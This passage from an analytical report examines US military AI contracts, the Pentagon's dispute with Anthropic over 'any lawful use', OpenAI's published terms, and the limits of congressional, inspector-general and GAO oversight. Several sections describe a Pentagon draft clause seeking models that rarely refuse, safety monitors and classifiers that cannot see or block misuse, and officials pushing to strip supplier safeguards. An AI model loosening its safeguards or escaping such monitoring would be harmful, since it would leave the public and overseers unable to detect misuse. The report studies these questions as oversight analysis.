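- Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to investigate.
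- Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, suggested that the text might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full account of the error and then stopped replying.
- Days later the lawyer said that the text "was not the final version of that document". The "correct document" would follow, with no definite date.

The Intercept still did not have that correct document when it published its report on 8 September.

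OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the text appeared to be an earlier draft that the department had proposed. He said OpenAI rejected the wording, the department agreed to remove it, and the signed agreement does not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

| Item | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
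|---|---|---|
| Released text of P00003 | Someone wrote a clause asking OpenAI for models that rarely refuse | Whether both parties signed this text |
| Document signed on 6 February | The parties agreed on a version of P00003 that day | Whether that version contained the clause |
| Lawyer's first answer | The Pentagon's own lawyer took the text to be the signed one | Whether the lawyer had compared it with the original |
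| Lawyer's correction | The government no longer stands by the text as final | What the final text requires |
| Amendment of 27 February | The agreement still had a section on Mission Models | Everything the section requires |

Evans's denial is broader than Bliss's. Evans said that OpenAI had "never" agreed to such language, while Bliss spoke only of active contracts. Bliss's statement would be true even if OpenAI had accepted the clause on 6 February and the parties had replaced it three weeks later. Both men also denied only particular wording, and a contract could require much the same model in other words.

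The released text seems somewhat more likely than not to have been a draft. An office handling hundreds of pages can easily send out the wrong file, and both parties now say this one was not final. OpenAI's denial is also more credible than an ordinary corporate statement because it is specific and could be proved false if a lawsuit forced the release of the signed document. On the other hand, the first confirmation came from the person whose job was to know what the Pentagon had released. A signed copy would settle the matter quickly, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had produced one.

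Whether or not OpenAI agreed to the clause, the Pentagon appears to have wanted a model that seldom refused its requests, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. The document is therefore good evidence of the Pentagon's intentions but not of OpenAI's. If Evans is right, it even counts in OpenAI's favour, because it records a term the company turned down.

The text does not reveal why the Pentagon wanted minimal refusal. Khlaaf thought the term probably meant "little or no safeguards". The Intercept found that the public version of ChatGPT refused to help rank targets for drone strikes, so a model for that work would need looser limits. But a public model might also refuse to translate a captured bomb-making manual, which an army needs to do to protect its soldiers. An official with either task in mind could have written the clause. The phrase "national security problem sets"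 covers both, so even finding the clause in the signed text would not show what the model was for.

### The agreements for classified networks

Far less is public about the agreements that put commercial models on classified networks. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the heads of seven companies to ask how their agreements limited surveillance, autonomous weapons and other military uses. MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms* quotes her complaint that the department had given "no details of the breadth or substance of the contracts" beyond permission for lawful operational use, despite earlier requests from Congress. Neither the department nor the companies had published the agreements. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) cites sources including newspaper articles,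 a think tank's guide and a Pentagon press release, so she seems to have been relying on much the same information as the public.

The FOIA release added only OpenAI's agreement of 27 February, an amendment with a section called "System Oversight" that the government redacted completely. The section might give OpenAI the right to inspect how the military uses its model, or give the military the right to inspect OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists the uses the company says it has ruled out, and the redacted section could show whether anyone checks for those uses.

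Contract files may also lack information because the parties never put it there. When DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether it had vetted the four companies' models for safe military use before making the awards in 2025, the office did not fully answer. If officials did test the models, the results would probably be in a separate file that a request for the contracts alone would not cover.

Future contract files may contain more about the models themselves. In October 2026 John Tenaglia, the Pentagon official in charge of contracting policy, issued standard language for buying large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, suppliers may have to hand over their acceptable use policies and documentation of the model. Depending on the use and its risks, officials may also ask how the developer trained and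 tested the model and what safeguards control its output. If they do, FOIA requesters will have new records to seek.

The new rules, however, enforce a presidential order that AI bought by the government should be truthful and ideologically neutral, and they do not require buyers to record what the model is for. They may also have the least effect on national security systems, which outsiders know least about. The White House memo behind the rules does not apply to those systems, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* points out, though it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable.

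### Reading China's award notices

Nobody outside the Chinese government has a comparable set of contracts between the People's Liberation Army and Chinese AI companies, and no foreign journalist could sue to get one. But Chinese military buyers publish some of their tenders and the names of the winners. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses 2,857 of these notices, all for AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The notices name 1,560 suppliers.

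The researchers looked most closely at the 338 suppliers that had won at least two awards. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 reported no state ownership, and about two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. This suggests that the Chinese military draws on a wide range of young private firms, and that anyone watching only the traditional arms makers would miss many suppliers.

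The notices have the same weaknesses as American award announcements, and some of their own. An award notice can show that a firm won a contract, but not that it delivered a working system or that a unit adopted it. Counting awards gives a small laboratory purchase the same weight as a large programme. The count also depends on what the researchers treat as AI, and a seller may call ordinary equipment "intelligent" to appeal to the buyer. The findings on ownership cover only repeat winners, not the 1,222 suppliers that appeared once.

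The largest gap in these records is secret procurement. Buyers are least likely to publish notices for the most sensitive systems, so the published sample probably contains too much routine equipment and too few of the systems a rival government would most like to know about. The notices also don't show whether private firms have a larger or smaller share of the secret work than of the published work.

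Limits on access also make trends in procurement records hard to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Beijing had restricted foreign access to several kinds of database, including procurement documents, partly because American think tanks had used them to study sensitive Chinese practices. If researchers find half as many AI awards in a later year, the army may have bought less, officials may have published less, or a website may have stopped loading for visitors from abroad. Researchers can partly guard against misreading such a drop by checking whether notices for unrelated goods, such as uniforms or furniture, fell at the same time.

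### Common errors in reading the records

A purchase doesn't prove deployment, though people often read it that way. Poulson gives the example of the Army's "ill-fated" project to get augmented reality goggles from Microsoft under an other transaction agreement with a ceiling of $22 billion. Anyone who predicted the Army's future equipment from that ceiling would have been badly wrong, and the ceilings on the 2025 AI agreements are less than a hundredth as large.

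A system can also be in use where its maker has no contract. Claude reached military users through Palantir's software as well as through Anthropic's own dealings with the Pentagon. Use may continue even after officials cancel a supplier. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's order banning Anthropic's services. A search of Anthropic's contracts alone would not have revealed this use.

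Readers can easily mistake a draft for an agreement, as P00003 shows, and the Anthropic dispute caused similar confusion. In March 2026, the blogger Zvi warned in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that people were discussing three separate documents: the contract Anthropic signed in 2025, a replacement that it and the Pentagon never agreed on, and OpenAI's new contract. The terms the Pentagon demanded for the replacement show what it wanted, but Anthropic never worked under them.

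Even careful accounts of these documents can conflict. Zvi, who had not seen the wording of the 2025 contract and relied on other sources, was confident that it covered classified networks and prohibited mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the decision chain. The Intercept describes the 2025 deals as agreements to build prototypes, and reports that Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks because that deal lacked such prohibitions. Both could be partly right, since Claude was also available through Palantir. The signed, unredacted 2025 text would show whether Anthropic had its limits in writing from the start or asked for them only later, which matters a good deal in judging how firmly the company held them.

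Readers of procurement records can easily take a missing record as evidence that no work was done. None of the documents that The Intercept received on Google and xAI contains an oversight section like OpenAI's, but the government had not yet handed over the two companies' agreements for classified networks, where such a section would be most likely to appear. The released documents are therefore not enough to conclude that Google and xAI asked for no oversight of their systems.

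Records can also vanish after publication. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* describes the deletion of entries covering roughly $200 million of AI surveillance contracts. The largest was a $142 million contract with the staffing company ECS Federal for drone and satellite surveillance work under Project Maven, with the codename "Pavement". A defence official cited national security exceptions in the acquisition rules to justify the deletions. Anyone who first searched the database afterwards would have found no sign of the contracts, but Poulson could report them because he knew what it had contained before. Researchers therefore have good reason to save a dated copy of any record they may later need.

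## What a developer's promises and refusals prove

A signed contract shows what a company agreed to supply. Companies also publish promises about what they will never supply and occasionally turn a government down. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude without two restrictions. The next day OpenAI signed an agreement that it said protected the same two limits. How much either act reveals about a company's intentions depends on how much a company with different intentions would have lost by doing the same.

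### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it requires no sacrifice from the speaker, binds nobody and is hard to check. The press release promising lawful use, described earlier, is an example. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides gain from the truth, as when a supplier tells an army which battery fits its radio. It is nearly worthless when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true.

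The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act can be informative when words are not. In his simplest example, employers cannot directly distinguish productive workers, who are worth 2 to them, from less productive ones, who are worth 1. Education doesn't improve anyone's skill, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a productive worker only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker would spend 0.75 to earn an extra 1, while a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Only productive workers therefore get the education, which lets employers tell the two groups apart.

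The signal works because education burdens one group more than the other. If it burdened everyone equally, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing, however heavy the burden. A costly signal is therefore an act that would burden an insincere party more than a sincere one.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make its threats credible. It can sink costs by spending money at once on something it would not do if it were bluffing, such as moving troops. Or it can tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it only if it backs down, such as making a public commitment that voters would punish it for abandoning.

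AI companies can signal their intentions by sinking costs or by tying their hands. A company that turns down a contract sinks a cost, because it loses the revenue whatever it does next. A company that makes a promise to its staff and customers ties its hands if they would leave over a breach. But staff and customers can punish only a breach they hear about, so a public promise about a classified network constrains the company only weakly.

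### Why secrecy is weak evidence

Secrecy is weak evidence of hostile aims, though people sometimes argue that a developer with decent aims would have nothing to hide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 military AI programmes have hostile aims, and that officials keep 95 per cent of the hostile programmes and 80 per cent of the benign ones secret. Then 95 hostile programmes and 720 benign ones are secret. An observer who learns only that a programme is secret should raise the probability of hostile aims from 10 per cent to 95 in 815, or 11.7 per cent.

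Openness would be more informative in this example. Only 5 of the 185 open programmes are hostile, so learning that a programme is open lowers the probability to 2.7 per cent.

Secrecy is stronger evidence of hostile aims when benign programmes of the same kind are usually open. If officials hid only 10 per cent of the benign programmes, secrecy would raise the probability of hostile aims to about 51 per cent. An observer should therefore ask how often benign work of that type is secret. Benign targeting software is nearly always secret, while a benign tool that sorts job applications should rarely be.

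### The dispute over "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This partly settles the disagreement over the 2025 terms, because Anthropic had both limits in writing before the dispute, at least in the policy that its partner companies accepted on the department's behalf. Under those terms, the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

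In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use an AI system for any purpose it considers legal. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in any department contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if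 it preferred.

The department argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. A commander does need to know in advance whether a tool will work, but Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the operation. Before the department acted, Amodei had also told it that the company did not object to that use.

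On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called his concerns "understandable" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The following afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, a label that Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal notices arrived on 4 March and relied on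 two laws. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, published part of the text the next day and announced additional wording on surveillance on 2 March. It said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. The department's May agreements for classified networks included eight companies, one of which was OpenAI. The terms for the other seven remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them obtained limits like OpenAI's.

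### Two courts and one motive

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the one before her and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In a four-page memo that served as the official justification, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling the government had stopped defending that claim and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company.

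Lin inferred the government's motive from its conduct. Officials who really feared sabotage, she reasoned, would not have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the model, kept negotiating after the designation, or discussed sensitive work with the company's newer model, Mythos. These actions are much easier to explain if the officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Outsiders can test a developer's stated aim the same way, by asking which of its actions would make no sense if that aim were sincere.

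The ruling still allows the department to decline Claude or switch suppliers by lawful means, as National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains. The government had 60 days to appeal, but an appeal would not by itself have suspended the order.

The other designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges refused to suspend the designation, and MeriTalk quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, whereas the law in Lin's case refers to an "adversary".

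The appeals court majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. In the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks that the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

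The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the designation it reviewed arose from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's advocacy. The courts were judging separate legal orders, but both orders came from the same events and much the same record. Judges can differ about an intention even when they have the government's emails and sworn statements.

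On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

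In the meantime the department can bar Claude from its own work and from work that contractors do for it, though other federal agencies can use the model. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two limits in the court record.

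### What each company's terms forbid

OpenAI has claimed that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The published wording of OpenAI's agreement supports the claim for some uses but weakens it for others, because several of its prohibitions apply only where a law or policy already forbids the use.

| Use | Anthropic's conditions | OpenAI's published terms |
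|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws", including with purchased personal data |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate condition | Forbidden where the same authorities require a human to approve the decision |
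| Everything else | Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions | All lawful purposes |

The difference is clearest for weapons. Anthropic's condition would bind the department even if lethal autonomous weapons were entirely legal. OpenAI's clause would let the department use the model to direct an autonomous weapon wherever no rule requires human control. The main internal rule, the department's own Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can revise it.

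OpenAI says that later changes will not matter because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this. It specifies the January 2023 version of the directive only in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, but the wording does not require it to.

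On surveillance, OpenAI's March wording is stronger than its original text and in one respect more specific than Anthropic's condition. It expressly covers buying location data and other personal records from commercial brokers, which US agencies have done without a warrant. It also has no threshold of scale, whereas Anthropic's condition applies to "mass" surveillance, a term open to dispute. But OpenAI's ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so an analyst who sweeps up Americans' messages while studying foreigners might not breach it. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could also mean that the ban does not apply where the law permits surveillance. OpenAI also reports an assurance that the National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies will not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract language it quoted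 does not include this.

The department accepted OpenAI's limits and rejected Anthropic's, which is some evidence of the department's aims. It evidently wanted to keep the final say over what its rules allow. This does not show that it planned mass surveillance or autonomous killing. OpenAI says the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and an official who believed that could still refuse on principle to let a supplier write the rule.

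### Whether a supplier can see a breach

Anthropic could not have known whether the military kept to its conditions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The company cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot change a model or shut it down once the department is running it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. This is why Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part in the Minab school strike.

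Anthropic's lack of access to its model helped it in court, because it meant the company could not sabotage the model during a battle. A supplier with enough access to check for breaches would find it harder to give that assurance. It could see operational secrets, and if it could also cut off the service, the department would have a better reason to call it a risk. Customers with secrets to protect will therefore tend to prefer suppliers that cannot check for breaches.

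A developer can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, which works even where the developer cannot see how the model is used. But the model can base a refusal only on the request and the material supplied with it. If an analyst asks it to match two lists of telephone numbers, the lists may not show whether the numbers belong to Americans or what will happen to those people afterwards. The developer also doesn't learn whether the model refused.

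OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The department reaches the model through a cloud service, and OpenAI runs the surrounding safety software, including classifiers that flag requests that look prohibited. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see considerably more than Anthropic could.

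Outsiders cannot confirm how much more. The published terms do not mention a right to inspect records of use, and the oversight section that might contain one is still redacted. A classifier has the same difficulty as the model, because a request made for a forbidden purpose can look ordinary. An engineer with a security clearance might recognise the purpose but could not describe it to the public, or to colleagues without the right access.

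OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement excludes. That exclusion would rule out a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its communications, but a drone with a reliable data link could in principle take its decisions from a model in a distant data centre.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if it found a breach. Its continued service is therefore weak evidence that it has found none, but only if it would actually end the contract over one. After what happened to Anthropic, a company in that position would have good reason to hesitate.

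### How much Anthropic's refusal proves

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is sincere about its limits. Suppose also that 50 per cent of sincere companies would refuse a demand to drop their limits, with the rest giving in under pressure, and that 5 per cent of insincere companies would refuse. A refusal then raises the probability of sincerity to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.025), or 91 per cent. But refusing can win a company admirers. If that led 20 per cent of insincere companies to refuse, the probability would be 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.10), or 71 per cent.

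The figure that fits Anthropic better depends on what the company expected when it refused. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, so Anthropic knew that it risked more than one contract. It later estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was suing over the damage, so it had reason to make these estimates high.

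The government described the cost as smaller. According to the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. They said contractors could even use it as a general tool for writing military software, unless the department separately told them not to.

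The refusal also brought Anthropic support. In October a former CIA director, Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Such support is valuable to a company that presents itself as unusually careful. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November, the largest sum any company has raised that way. The listing shows that the refusal did not ruin the company. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic expected in February, when its managers could not have known that a judge would suspend the measures within a month.

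On balance, the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic cared about the two limits. An insincere company could easily have accepted the clause and issued a reassuring statement. Anthropic and the government also both wanted a deal, and the emails show months of detailed bargaining over wording, so the refusal is less likely to have been purely a publicity stunt. But it is evidence only about those two limits. Anthropic had already agreed to give up most of its other restrictions, and it did not object to Claude's use in military operations that stayed within the two it kept.

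Accepting the clause is weaker evidence than refusing it. With the first set of numbers, the probability that a company is sincere falls only from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent if it accepts, because half of the sincere companies also accept. A sincere company might think it could do more good by staying involved, which is roughly the argument OpenAI made.

The designation probably made acceptance even less informative. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. If the threat of punishment led only 10 per cent of sincere companies and 1 per cent of insincere ones to refuse, a refusal would still raise the probability of sincerity to 91 per cent, but acceptance would lower it only to 48 per cent. The companies that signed in May had seen what happened to Anthropic, so their signatures are very weak evidence of what each would have preferred.

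### Promises that lapsed

Google and OpenAI both once had public rules that would have excluded much of the military work they now do. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, Google decided not to renew its contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list of excluded uses in February 2025, and two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defended the new principles by pointing to global competition over AI. Five months later, the company had a prototype agreement with the US Department of Defense.

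OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people. Within 18 months it too had a prototype agreement.

These reversals do not prove that either company was lying at the start. Google gave up real business in 2018, which is some evidence that its managers meant what they said. But that loss did not stop a later management from changing course. A published principle constrains a company only while staff and customers would punish it for a change, and by 2025 Google evidently thought it could bear the reaction.

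Outsiders knew about both reversals because anyone could compare the old web page with the new one. A limit in a classified contract can be removed with less notice. OpenAI's terms restrict what the department may do with the model, but the two parties can agree to change them, and outsiders have no right to be told.

Anthropic's limits could lapse too. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough for them in early 2026. If a later model passed the company's own tests, Anthropic could drop that limit without contradicting his reason.

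## Cleared overseers and inside sources

If a limit is removed from a classified contract, a senator or auditor with the right clearance may be able to find out. Everyone else has to judge the programme by judging the person who saw it. That person's assurance is useful only to the extent that they would be likely to raise an alarm if something were wrong.

In an invented example, an overseer has an 80 per cent chance of seeing the part of a programme where a breach occurred, a 70 per cent chance of recognising the breach and a 50 per cent chance of being free to report it. The public would then hear of 28 per cent of breaches. An observer who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the programme keeps to its limits should raise that estimate to only 58 per cent after hearing no complaint. If the overseer had a 90 per cent chance of being free to report, the estimate should rise to 67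 per cent.

An outsider can get a rough idea of these chances by asking:

- Who appoints the overseer, and who can dismiss them or stop an inquiry?
- Can they search for programmes and documents themselves, or do they see only what officials bring them?
- Do they have staff who can test a technical claim about an AI system?
- Whom may they tell about a bad finding, and who can delete parts of their report?
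- Have they ever published something that the agency wanted to keep quiet?

### Congress, inspectors general and the courts

Congress controls federal spending, and the president cannot dismiss its members. US law requires the executive branch to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, while the armed services committees oversee weapons. But officials choose what to include in their briefings. The Senate intelligence committee learned much more about the CIA's detention and interrogation programme when its staff spent years reading more than six million pages of the agency's records. The committee concluded in a summary published in 2014 that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. No committee has publicly reported on a military AI programme in similar depth.

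Members may also know things they cannot say. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, but Senate secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public learned of the collection in June 2013, from documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden.

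However, Wyden had been warning since 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government secretly interpreted its surveillance powers. A senator whose warning is baseless loses credibility with colleagues who have seen the same briefings. A vague public warning from a cleared legislator therefore deserves more weight than the silence of other cleared legislators.

An inspector general works inside the department he or she examines and has a permanent staff of auditors and investigators. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) has published a redacted evaluation of how CDAO, the department's AI office, governs and buys AI. The inspectors listed one recommendation as closed, which they do only after checking that managers have made the agreed correction. Briefings to Congress rarely give outsiders that kind of check.

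But the law lets the Secretary of Defense stop an audit that would need access to operational plans, intelligence or similarly sensitive matters, as long as Congress is told. In January 2025 President Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Their successors know they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome report.

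Federal judges are harder to remove, and they can order officials to produce documents and sworn statements, as they did in Anthropic's case. But they can act only on the cases that reach them, and people who don't know a secret system has affected them have no reason to sue. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence surveillance in closed hearings, usually hears only from the government. In 2011 one of its judges, John Bates, complained that for the third time in less than three years the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The judges learned of these errors because the government eventually admitted them.

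### The GAO review of October 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, and the president cannot simply order it to drop a review. On 14 October 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence*, an unusually detailed public account of how the Pentagon oversees its own AI. The report describes the department's "Responsible AI" policy, which grew out of ethical principles adopted in 2020. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wrote the central guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies had to carry it out.

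GAO surveyed ten of these bodies, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

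| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Project requirements aligned with the tenets | Four reported none |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

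Any targeting system has some risk in battle, so a team that found none may not have looked very hard, and the six that identified risks are not necessarily the ones to worry about. The three "don't know" answers on monitoring are more troubling, because without monitoring nobody can compare what a system does in use with what officials said it was for. However, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). She also noted that the tenets came from a memo rather than a binding department instruction.

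Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps told GAO the Defense Department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force complained that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics. So some of the people responsible for checking secret systems lacked either the tools or the supplier information to do it.

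The review also reports that CDAO's Responsible AI Division, the department's central oversight staff, had permission for ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve.

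The division had also lost some independence. CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary who later negotiated with Anthropic. In its January 2026 strategy, the department added that Responsible AI should use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", so the division's staff had to help remove safeguards that suppliers had written.

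None of this proves that the department wanted its oversight to fail. Reorganisations often leave posts empty, and the officials blamed the council's gap on other work, including guidance on generative AI. But budgets and staffing are harder to fake than a statement of principles. Hegseth also argued openly, in a January speech quoted by NPR, that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September that recent events had increased their concern that agencies were putting adoption ahead of governance.

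GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October. GAO cannot force it to do either. GAO had earlier recommended that the department set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. It recorded that the department had promised to act by September 2026 but had sent no further information as of September 2025.

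### What a sample of ten can show

GAO warned that the ten projects cannot be used to estimate how common any problem is across the department. In a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent. GAO did not choose these projects at random, so even that range does not apply.

A small sample can still prove that something exists. Four projects without requirements aligned to the tenets refute any claim that every project has them. The sample is much weaker evidence of absence. If a tenth of the department's 378 known AI uses had some serious fault, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about one time in three. It would nearly always miss a fault that affected only a few.

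The answers were also self-reports, which GAO collected between June and August 2025. It updated the project summaries to March 2026, but the survey came before the January strategy and the May agreements to put commercial models on classified networks. The review is therefore much better evidence of the department's habits than of what it now does with Claude's successors or rivals. The ten bodies also did not include the National Security Agency. GAO found a similar gap in 2022, when the Pentagon's inventory of its AI activities left out classified ones.

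### Executive Order 14438

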